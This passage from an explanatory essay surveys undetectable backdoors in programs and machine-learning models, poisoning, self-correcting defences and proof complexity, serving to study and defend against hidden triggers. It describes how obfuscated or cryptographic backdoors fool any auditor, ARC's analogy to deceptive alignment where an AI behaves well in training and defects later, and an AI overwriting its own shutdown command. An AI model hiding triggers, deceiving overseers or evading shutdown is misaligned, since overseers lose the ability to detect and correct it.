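1. Take a batch of vectors that are either ordinary normal samples or pancakes with an unknown secret.
2. Use them as the lists in the hidden layer and train the rest of the model as usual. This step doesn't require the secret.
3. Give the finished model to the auditor. If the vectors were ordinary, this is exactly how an honest model is made. If they were pancakes, it is exactly how a backdoored model is made.
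4. Use the auditor's verdict as the answer for the batch.

An efficient auditor would therefore provide an efficient way to solve the lattice problems. The argument doesn't depend on how the auditor works, so it applies equally to a statistical test of the weights and to a very capable AI model.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the company used the bank's own data, ran exactly the agreed training algorithm, and proved that it had done so, the model could still contain the backdoor. The bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

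This backdoor is replicable because Activate adds the same key, s, to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed input to get s.

The method also applies to very few of the models in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it works only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Most modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

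### Whether the key is worth having

Aaronson wrote in late 2025 that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had recently pointed out "technical issues" with the 2022 paper, but he didn't say what they were. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes an objection and credits it to Christ and Gunn. Since Vafa co-wrote that paper, that objection is probably at least part of what Aaronson meant.

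The objection is that Goldwasser and colleagues never showed that the attacker has an advantage over outsiders. For the backdoor based on Gaussian pancakes, outsiders without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker.

A rough calculation suggests why. Raising one number in the input by 1 changes the total in each hidden unit by one entry of its list g, a random number of typical size 1. The cosine repeats whenever the total changes by 1, so each unit's new output is almost unrelated to its old one, and the model's new answer is close to a coin toss. Trying a few positions should therefore reverse the answer. The attacker's s is usually a larger change than the outsider's, because it changes many numbers in the input by about 2 each.

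Goldwasser and colleagues had claimed the opposite. For inputs with d numbers, they put the size of the attacker's change at about d^ε for some small ε. The corresponding figure was about √d for adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool a model nobody has tampered with.

The objection doesn't affect the proof of undetectability. The backdoored model still looks exactly like an honest one, but the honest one is so fragile that the backdoor adds little. The key still lets the attacker reverse an answer on the first try, without running the model to check. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness when the original model is robust, because outsiders can't forge the signatures.

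### A weakness that honest models share

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a different backdoor and proved that its key is valuable. The first layer of their network multiplies the input, a list of n integers, by a fixed table A of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. This compresses the input to a much shorter list of m numbers. The later layers can compute any function that doesn't stretch or shrink distances too much.

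The attacker picks a secret list z, in which every entry is 1 or −1, then draws each row of A so that its entries, multiplied by the matching entries of z, add up to almost zero. With n = 4, for example, z might be (1, −1, 1, 1) and a row might be (0.80, 1.10, −0.50, 0.81). Adding z to the input changes that row's result by 0.80 − 1.10 − 0.50 + 0.81 = 0.01. Every number in the input has changed by 1, but the compressed version, and therefore the model's output, is almost the same. The attacker can thus make the model treat two very different inputs as nearly identical, which could help get a harmful input past a filter, but can't choose the model's answer this way.

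Honest tables contain such lists too, because when n is much larger than m, some of the 2^n possible choices of z nearly cancel against every row by chance. The attacker's method makes tables with many such lists slightly more likely, but has little other effect. Ignoring logarithmic factors, any auditor can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), which is 1% if m is 100 and n is a million. This limit holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing power, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable. They also show that an efficient auditor can gain about that much over guessing. Since √(m/n) isn't negligible, the backdoor isn't undetectable in the stricter sense used above.

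Models of this kind without a backdoor also have triggers, so checking whether one exists would not help an auditor. The attacker's advantage is knowing one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any efficient method of finding a comparable z would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. They define a backdoor's strength as the ratio between the best result an efficient outsider can get and the result the key guarantees. This ratio grows exponentially with n/m for their own backdoor, and they say it is below 1 for the 2022 backdoor based on pancakes.

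### Perfect obfuscation is impossible

The white-box results so far depend on particular kinds of network that ordinarily contain random numbers. To hide a backdoor in an arbitrary program, an attacker could try obfuscation, rewriting the program so that it behaves the same but its text reveals as little as possible about how it works.

An ideal obfuscation method would turn any program into a virtual black box, so that anything someone could efficiently learn from the obfuscated code, they could also learn by running it on inputs of their choice. An attacker could use such a method to turn black-box undetectability into white-box undetectability. But Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can turn every program into a virtual black box.

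The counterexample is a program that contains two long random secrets, a and b, and has two modes. In the first mode, it returns b if the input is a, and 0 otherwise. In the second mode, it takes the code of another program as input, runs that code on a, and returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

A dummy version of this program always returns 0 in its first mode. Someone who can only run the two programs can't tell them apart without guessing a secret. But someone who has the code can give the program a copy of itself in the second mode, where the real program returns 1 and the dummy returns 0. This works no matter how thoroughly the code is scrambled, because a scrambled copy still has to behave like the original. So for this program, any version of the code reveals something that black-box access doesn't.

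### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The formal definition applies to Boolean circuits, which have a fixed number of input bits and always finish. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve iO under assumptions that cryptographers consider well-founded.

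The five-clause login program from earlier behaves exactly like an ordinary login program, because its formula is unsatisfiable. If a developer pads the two programs to the same length and obfuscates both, iO guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell which is which. This guarantee doesn't directly cover the four-clause program, which behaves differently because it lets people in when the flags are 0, 1, 1.

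A backdoored program always behaves differently from the honest one on some input, so iO doesn't seem to help the attacker. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that iO's guarantees weren't strong enough for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets.

Their proof uses a program that contains the honest program, a malicious one, and a stored string r of 256 bits. If part of the input is a seed from which a pseudorandom generator produces r, the malicious program runs. Otherwise the honest one does. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

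1. The honest program on its own.
2. The combined program with a truly random r. Almost certainly no seed produces r, so the malicious part can never run and the program behaves exactly like the honest one. By the guarantee of iO, no efficient auditor can distinguish the two.
3. The combined program with an r that the attacker produced from a secret seed. This program has a trigger. But an auditor who could distinguish it from the previous one could also distinguish the generator's output from random bits, by building the program around a given string and examining the result. If the generator is secure, no efficient auditor can do this.

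An efficient auditor therefore can't distinguish the honest program from the backdoored one, even with the complete code of either. The harmless intermediate program does what the SAT plan was meant to do, using a random string instead of an unsatisfiable formula. In the stored-hash backdoor, an auditor could find the suspicious line and reject the program because of it, but here the obfuscation hides that line as well.

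Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature in the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. To apply the result to neural networks, they convert a network into a circuit, obfuscate it, and convert it back. For language models, they need a way to hide the seed in an ordinary prompt, such as a pattern of deliberate typing errors. They assume such a method exists and leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

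The table compares the four backdoors.

| Backdoor | Honest procedure | Undetectable to | Does one trigger reveal others? | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any training method | Black-box auditors | No | One-way functions exist |
| Gaussian pancakes (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random Fourier features | White-box auditors | Yes | Lattice problems are hard |
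| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Some deep networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box auditors, apart from a small advantage | Yes | Lattice problems are hard (needed only to show that the key is valuable) |
| Obfuscated program (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any training method, followed by obfuscation | White-box auditors | No | iO and one-way functions exist |

### What this means for ordinary code

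Most of these results concern trained models, but the central theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is about circuits, so it also covers ordinary programs with limits on input length and running time. Someone could in principle hide a backdoor in a login program this way, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that iO is still far too inefficient to use in practice.

Even a fast version would help an attacker only where honest people used it too. The theorem establishes that an obfuscated backdoored program looks like an obfuscated honest one. Neither looks anything like normal source code. A project that expects readable code can simply refuse anything obfuscated, and it would lose little by doing so, because honest contributors rarely have a reason to submit such code. (A stricter project could refuse any code that comes without a proof of safety.)

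This defence is weaker where people already accept things they can't read. Companies sell programs as machine code, partly to protect their trade secrets. The weights of a neural network are unreadable even when its developers have nothing to hide. The xz project had accepted binary test files for years.

A few unexplained numbers can be enough to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published as a standard. Its algorithm was public, but it used two constants whose origin nobody had explained. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number relating them and used it to predict the generator's output. Like Bogdanov and colleagues' z, the secret number exists whether or not anyone knows it, so an auditor can't tell from the constants whether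 anyone does. Users could still refuse constants that came without an explanation.

The theorems limit only what an auditor can learn from the program itself. An auditor of ordinary code may also have other evidence, such as who wrote a change and whether they had a plausible reason for it.

### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can't control the code or the random numbers may still be able to poison a model by slipping harmful examples into its training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't get the kind of protection that signatures provide.

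Suppose an attacker trains a model on examples labelled as triggers or normal inputs, and the model learns to recognise triggers in general. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check should be, then neither the defender nor the attacker's model can learn it this way.

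Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more data. When finding the key meant solving a lattice-type problem, both stayed at chance level.

The result applies only if the attacker's rule affects training through the labels alone and the defender has a representative set of triggers. A defender who has never seen the backdoor used may have no triggers. The result is also about recovering the rule that defines the triggers, so it doesn't show that an auditor can tell whether a model has a backdoor. But it suggests that an attacker who wants cryptographic protection needs more control over the model than poisoned labels give.

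### Why a more intelligent auditor doesn't help

The theorems cover every polynomial-time algorithm. An AI auditor running on real computers is an algorithm that can take only a limited number of steps, so the theorems apply to it however intelligent it is. If the assumptions hold and the attacker uses long enough keys, a superhuman auditor reading the weights of a backdoored model would do no better than a careless one.

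But nobody has proved the assumptions, and a very capable AI system might discover a fast algorithm for lattice problems. That would expose the backdoor based on pancakes and break much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues say that neural networks have so far broken no standard cryptographic scheme and that nobody expects them to. A clever auditor would probably have more success looking for the attacker's mistakes, such as a short key or a badly written function like the one that slowed down logins in xz.

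Aaronson suggests that developers could use the same barrier against a dangerous AI system. They would train it to shut down on receiving a secret phrase, and hide this behaviour so that the system couldn't find the phrase by examining its own weights. But he warns that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. The system could wrap itself in a program that overwrites any output resembling a shutdown command, without learning the phrase.

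## Getting correct results from a program that may be backdoored

People who use a program they don't trust can sometimes get around a backdoor without finding it, much like Aaronson's imagined AI system. They often need only one correct answer, not a verdict on the whole program, and for some problems they can get that answer even if the program contains an undetectable backdoor.

### Checking one answer

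Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking in 1989. A checker takes a program's input and output and determines whether the output is correct. Suppose a company uses an outside supplier's program to sort payments by date, and a backdoor drops one payment whenever the list contains a certain reference number. After each run, a short checker can check whether the dates are in order and the output contains exactly the same payments as the input. This exposes the missing payment even if nobody at the company knows about the reference number. The checker only has to check the run that happened, so it avoids the search through possible inputs that makes auditing hard.

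The company could also check the answer by recomputing it from scratch, but then it wouldn't need the supplier's program. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later ruled this out for a related tool, which tests whether a program is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that the tool must run faster than any correct program for the same task, not counting its calls to the program under test.

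A checker can reject a wrong answer, but the user still doesn't have the right one.

### Correcting a wrong answer

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that for some functions, a user can get the right answer from a program that gives the wrong one. Suppose a program P should compute f(x) = 7x mod 101, the remainder after dividing 7x by 101, for x from 0 to 100. An attacker has made it return 0 when x is 42. The correct value is 92, because 7 × 42 = 294 and 294 − 202 = 92. The user can recover it like this:

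1. Pick a random number r from 0 to 100.
2. Run P on 42 + r and on r, subtracting 101 from the first input if it is over 100.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first, and add 101 if the result is negative.

If r is 10, P returns 61 for the input 52 and 70 for the input 10. The difference is −9, and adding 101 gives 92. The method works because 7(42 + r) − 7r equals 7 × 42 for every r. It fails only if one of the two inputs is 42, which happens when r is 0 or 42. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore 2/101, or about 2%. If the user does this three times and takes the majority answer, the chance falls to about 1 in 860.

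The attacker had to choose where P would be wrong before the user picked the random number that determines which inputs P receives. Whatever x the user is interested in, each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. So if P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, a single attempt fails with probability at most 2ε, and repetition helps as long as 2ε is below one half.

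P must also answer each query without access to the other. If it stored 52 and then received 10, it could subtract them to find the user's real input, 42, and falsify its second answer. Running each query in a fresh copy of the program prevents this. The user also needs trusted code for the additions and subtractions.

Correcting a program's output doesn't prevent the program from doing other damage. The xz backdoor ran an attacker's commands on the server, and a correct answer from the library wouldn't have undone them. A user who runs suspect code still has to isolate it from everything it could damage.

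### Making sure that most answers are right

The correction method needs a program that is right on most inputs, which ordinary random testing can establish. If P were wrong on 1% of inputs, it would pass 1,000 random tests only about once in 23,000 attempts. These tests would almost certainly miss a trigger that affects one input in 2^64. But the correction method also runs P on random inputs, so such a trigger is almost certain not to affect the result.

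Random testing normally requires some known correct answers to compare with, but Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a way to do without most of them. For the example above, the tester picks random numbers x1 and x2 and checks that P(x1 + x2) equals P(x1) + P(x2), modulo 101. A program that computed 8x would also pass this test, so the tester also checks that P(z + 1) equals P(z) + 7 for random z. A program that nearly always passes both tests must compute 7x on most inputs.

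For multiplication modulo a number R, Warmbrand gives a tester that passes programs with an error rate of at most 1 in 864 and fails those with an error rate of at least 1 in 16. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail. The user can make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as they like.

The correction method for multiplication randomly splits x into x1 + x2 and y into y1 + y2, uses the program to compute x1y1, x1y2, x2y1 and x2y2, and adds the results. It splits both numbers because, if it split only x, an attacker could falsify every product involving one particular y, a tiny share of all inputs, and the method would always fail for that y. If the program's error rate is at most 1 in 16, all four products are correct at least three quarters of the time. By Warmbrand's formula, reducing the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million takes 166 rounds, or 664 calls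 to the program instead of one.

### Why most software doesn't allow this

These methods depend on a property called random self-reducibility. A function f has this property if f(x) is easy to compute from the values of f at a few other inputs, each of which is random when taken alone. Warmbrand's list of suitable functions includes integer and modular multiplication, modular exponentiation, and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields. *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik, 1994) states that every self-correction method then known used some form of this property, though nobody had proved that all such methods must.

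Most software, including login programs, web servers and compilers, lacks this property because its specification doesn't connect the right output for one input to the right outputs for unrelated ones. For example, you can't work out whether "let_me_in" should open an account from what a login program should do with a handful of random passwords.

Many purely mathematical problems probably lack the property too. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem had it, with a method that chooses all its queries before seeing any answers, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Most theorists believe that this hierarchy, an infinite series of classes built on top of NP, doesn't collapse. So a user probably can't correct a backdoored SAT solver this way.

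### Removing a backdoor from a model without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses self-correction to remove backdoors from certain machine-learning models without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The attacker may supply any model that is accurate on average, and can make it behave however they like on a few chosen inputs. The defender wraps the model in a procedure whose answers must be accurate on average and almost the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. A backdoor in the model therefore has almost no effect on the answers.

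This requires two conditions. The supplied model must be accurate enough, which the defender can check on a random sample of labelled data, and the correct answers must approximately follow a rule of some known, simple kind. The second condition is the only security assumption, and it concerns the world the model describes, which the attacker doesn't control.

One procedure handles linear rules, in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of n numbers plus a constant. The subtraction method from the example doesn't work here, because adding a fixed amount to a random point can move it outside the range the model was built for. In the example, arithmetic modulo 101 wraps around, so adding 42 to a random number gives another random number. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw a line through x*, the input the user cares about, and pick two points on it so that each, taken alone, is uniformly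 random over the whole range. The model's answers at these points determine a linear rule along the line, and extending that rule to x* gives a corrected answer. The procedure repeats this many times and takes the median of the corrected answers.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. Suppose the two points are at distances 4 and 5 from x*, and the correct answers there are 11 and 13. The rule rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the answer at x* is 3. If the model returns 13.1 instead of 13, the estimate at x* becomes 2.6, an error four times as large. With many inputs, random points tend to be far from x* and at similar distances, which magnifies errors further. The basic guarantee requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error the user will tolerate, or 2,000 times smaller when n is 100. Within that tolerance, the attacker can still choose the answer. If the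 noise in the true data is harmless, an improved version of the method magnifies errors less and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

The procedure needs no labelled data of its own, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs, n. Training a new linear model from scratch takes on the order of n labelled examples, which is often feasible, so the advantage is modest. The advantage is larger for polynomial rules of degree d, where training takes about n^d examples. But for these rules the procedure can multiply errors by around (nd²)^d, which is over 700 million for 100 inputs and degree 3, before counting constants. Few models would be accurate enough for the procedure to work despite this growth in errors.

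Another procedure produces a complete clean model instead of one answer at a time. It applies to functions of n yes-or-no inputs, which can all be written as weighted sums of parities. A parity records whether the number of "yes" inputs in some group is odd or even. Every weight in the true function must be either zero or fairly large, as in shallow decision trees. The defender queries the supplied model to find which parities have large weights. These can still be found if the backdoor affects few inputs. The defender then estimates the weights from fresh labelled data and discards the supplied model. For decision trees of depth log n, this takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such trees from random examples alone. The supplied model must be wrong on at most 1/n² of inputs, up to a constant factor.

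Nobody has shown that the correct answers for spam filtering or fraud detection follow rules as simple as these. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

A more common defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over inputs close to x*. It helps against adversarial examples, but an attacker can plant wrong answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing accuracy elsewhere. The procedures above avoid this because they spread their queries over the whole range of inputs.

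### Judging one input at a time

A defender can also keep using the suspect program and try to recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which every function returns 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from a known class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.
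2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and must tell which. The defender can read the whole function and run it on further random inputs.

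An auditor who examines a program in advance has to find a trigger, or some other sign of a backdoor, without seeing an attacker's input. But an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor, which reveals it to a defender who is monitoring the inputs. With the stored-hash backdoor, for example, the defender can see when an input matches the stored value and can block the login if they act in time.

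If the attacker chose the trigger, the game would be hopeless for the defender, because the attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. The trigger also has to be chosen after f, since otherwise the attacker could make f behave oddly at x* and create f* by removing the oddity. Real saboteurs choose their own triggers, so a defence that succeeds in this game might fail in practice, but a real saboteur would also win wherever this restricted attacker does.

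If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how ε compares with the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, that probability is at least 98.5%. For the same d, if ε is 1/999 or more, the attacker can limit the defender to a 50% chance of winning.

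The defender can win by learning a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample, about 200,000 inputs in this example, is small enough that it probably contains none on which f and f* differ. The new function predicts what f would answer on the given input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

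The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. When a class has a polynomial-time learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false. In a collection of 2^n random functions, any two almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that closely matches f. The defender wins by never reporting a backdoor, even though no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. This example is artificial, partly because the functions would take exponential space to write down.

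### Decision trees and circuits

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and answers at a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender doesn't need learning and can just check the depth of the leaf that x* reaches. Each extra question halves the share of inputs that reach a leaf, so to change the answer on x* and hardly anywhere else, the attacker needs a very deep leaf. Because x* was chosen at random after f was fixed, it is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in f, so the deep leaf will usually be in f*.

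For trees with at most 100 leaves, a defender could raise an alarm whenever an input reaches depth 14 or more. With an honest tree and a random input, this causes a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If ε is below one in 100 million, the defender catches the trigger at least 99% of the time. The defence takes about as long as running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how a function reaches its answer. For Boolean formulas, a natural version would look for gates that receive unusual combinations of values. They describe a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, in which two formulas differ on one input out of 2^n. Every gate in the backdoored formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looked only for rare combinations would miss the backdoor.

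If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. To add the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the answer there. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for x* into the circuit and obfuscates the result.

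The proof uses a hypothetical circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the correct answer with the wrong one is also undetectable, because the punctured key doesn't reveal which is correct. So even a defender who has the trigger and the complete circuit can do no better than guessing.

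In this construction, the defender has no independent way to know the right answer. For some programs, a specification can provide one. If a login program lets someone in with the wrong password, a trusted password check exposes the violation, however well the attacker has obfuscated the code. The theorem is more troubling for trained models because people mostly use them for tasks where nobody can write such a check.

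### The analogy with deceptive AI systems

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later, when it notices clues that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the trustworthy model to f, the deceptive one to f*, and the clues to the trigger.

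In deceptive alignment, ordinary training produces the bad behaviour without a saboteur. ARC argues that ε would have to be small, because frequent misbehaviour during training would be trained out. By the theorem for unlimited computing power, a small ε should favour the defender.

The defender's strategy may not work against a deceptive model. It assumes that the trigger was chosen at random, so a new model learned from random samples will probably answer correctly on it. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it was in training. Learning a new model might also reproduce the deception, since learning caused it in the first place. Mechanistic defences could do better, for example by finding the part of the model that detects the end of training, but researchers have few examples of these.

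The result about circuits doesn't carry over directly either. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function, although people already struggle to understand how trained networks work. Developers can also watch the whole training process, an advantage the game doesn't give the defender. In the circuit construction, a defender who saw the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger.

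### Writing the component again

A user who has a specification can discard the suspect component and write a new one. This removes the old backdoor without having to find it, and the work depends on how much the component does, not on how many inputs it accepts. For a machine-learning model, the equivalent is training a new one on trusted data. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as the baseline, and any other defence has to take less work.

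But other programs may rely on behavior of the old program that isn't in any specification, so the developers have to study the suspect code and could copy the backdoor by mistake. New code also has new bugs, whereas years of use may have exposed the bugs in the old code. The person or AI model that writes the replacement could also plant another backdoor.

Keeping both versions and comparing their answers helps with the last problem. Warmbrand warns that a second program may well repeat the first one's mistakes, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. But two programmers working separately would almost never choose the same secret trigger. The user needs two programs, though, and someone to decide which is right when they disagree.

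Sometimes the easiest option is to do without the component. OpenSSH doesn't need the compression library liblzma to check logins. Its server, sshd, loaded liblzma only because some distributions had modified sshd to work with another piece of system software. Removing that link would have protected their login servers from the xz backdoor. Few users could do without the Linux kernel, or have the resources to rewrite its tens of millions of lines.

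## Whether every safe program has a short proof of safety

Someone who has to use a program as it is might want a proof that it is safe. If a safe program has limits on input length and running time, such a proof always exists, because it could list what the program does on every permitted input. But for 64-bit inputs, the list would cover 2^64 runs, which is too many for anyone to check. A useful proof has to be short, meaning its length is at most polynomial in the length of the program, and a computer must be able to check it in polynomial time.

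### NP versus coNP

In complexity theory, a proof system is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a program and a supposed proof of its safety, and accepts or rejects the proof. It must accept at least one proof, however long, for every safe program, and none for an unsafe program. This definition covers textbook logic, the software that checks mathematicians' proofs, and any system someone might invent later.

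If some proof system had a short proof of safety for every safe program, those proofs would be witnesses, so deciding whether a program is safe would be in NP. Since that problem is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a proof system exists.

Most theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, every proof system leaves some safe programs without a short proof, though different systems may fail on different programs. For any one safe program, someone could design a proof system that takes the program's safety as an axiom, but a proof in that system wouldn't persuade anyone who doubted the program was safe.

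Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a fast algorithm could solve any problem in coNP by solving the opposite problem and reversing the answer, which would make NP and coNP equal. Researchers have shown, however, that in particular proof systems some true statements have only very long proofs.

### Resolution and the pigeonhole formulas

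Resolution is a proof system for showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. It has one rule: from the clauses (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), derive (A ∨ B). A proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which has no parts and so can't be true. Theorists call such a proof a refutation. The five-clause formula from the login example has a refutation with five steps:

1. (x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ x2) give x2.
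2. x2 and (¬x2 ∨ x3) give x3.
3. x3 and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) give ¬x1.
4. x2 and (x1 ∨ ¬x2) give x1.
5. x1 and ¬x1 give the empty clause.

This proves that the five-clause login program has no trigger.

Now replace the five clauses with the pigeonhole formula from earlier, which puts n + 1 pigeons into n holes without sharing. The variable p(i, j) is true if pigeon i is in hole j. For each pigeon i, one clause requires it to be in some hole:

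p(i, 1) ∨ p(i, 2) ∨ … ∨ p(i, n)

For each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k, another clause forbids them to share it:

¬p(i, j) ∨ ¬p(k, j)

With 100 holes, the login program has 10,100 option flags and its formula has 505,101 clauses. The program is safe because 101 pigeons don't fit into 100 holes.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution has no short proof of the pigeonhole principle. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) states the theorem as a lower bound: every resolution refutation of the formula for n holes has size 2^Ω(n), which means at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0 and all large enough n. The formula has only about n³/2 clauses, so the size of its shortest refutation grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length.

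The bound is close to the best possible. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* notes that simple refutations exist with length 2^n, up to a polynomial factor. One such refutation shows, for every k and every set of k − 1 holes, that at least one of the first k pigeons is in a hole outside the set. Each of these facts follows from those for smaller sets. When the set contains all n holes, no hole is left outside it, so the clause is empty. The proof is exponentially long because there are 2^n sets of holes.

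Extra pigeons can make the proof shorter. According to *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019), Buss and Pitassi showed that refutations of length exp(O(√(n log n))) exist when the number of pigeons is about that large.

Haken's theorem doesn't show that NP ≠ coNP, because other proof systems can prove the same formulas in fewer steps. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole formulas have polynomial-length proofs if resolution is also allowed to define new variables. The proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left. New variables describe the resulting arrangement of n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole.

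Proving that NP ≠ coNP would require similar lower bounds for every proof system. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) claims such a bound for a system that extends resolution with statements about whether the number of true variables in a set is odd or even. The formula writes each pigeon's hole number in binary. The bound applies from 2^32 holes upwards, where a proof needs more than about 4 × 10^55 lines. The paper is a preprint written with substantial help from Claude and GPT models, so it deserves independent checking.

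### Why Haken's theorem limits SAT solvers

A standard CDCL solver produces a resolution proof as it runs. In the earlier example with five variables, the solver learned the clause (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) after a contradiction. The same clause follows in two resolution steps:

1. (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5) give (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4).
2. This clause and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) give (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3).

Every clause that the solver learns has a derivation of this kind, so when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses contain a refutation whose length is at most polynomial in the running time. If every refutation of the formula is exponentially long, the solver needs exponential time to report this, whatever guesses it makes.

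A solver can avoid this limit by using methods that resolution can't simulate efficiently, such as counting or defining new variables. But a plain CDCL solver will time out on the pigeonhole login program, even though the program is safe. A bounded model checker that relies on such a solver can time out too, so a timeout is poor evidence that a program has a trigger.

### Short proofs that nobody can find

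A short proof can exist and still be infeasible to find. Suppose NP = coNP, so every safe program has a short proof of safety. If a polynomial-time algorithm could always find these proofs, it could also decide whether any program has a trigger, by reporting one whenever it found no proof. That would solve SAT in polynomial time. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find all the proofs.

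Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

The obfuscated programs of Kalavasis and colleagues are a more concrete example. Suppose an honest developer obfuscates a simple login program and keeps the original program, the random numbers used in the obfuscation, and a short proof that the original is safe. Together these prove that the obfuscated program is safe, because a checker can verify the proof, repeat the obfuscation with the same random numbers, and confirm that the result matches.

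Under the same cryptographic assumptions, an outsider who receives only the obfuscated code can't efficiently find a proof like this. The backdoored version has no valid proof of safety, so an outsider who could efficiently find one for the honest program could tell the two apart, and Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no efficient auditor can do that. The developer could, however, supply the proof with the program.

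### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Even if some safe programs have no short proof of safety, there may be a weaker kind of evidence that a program is safe when its safety would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

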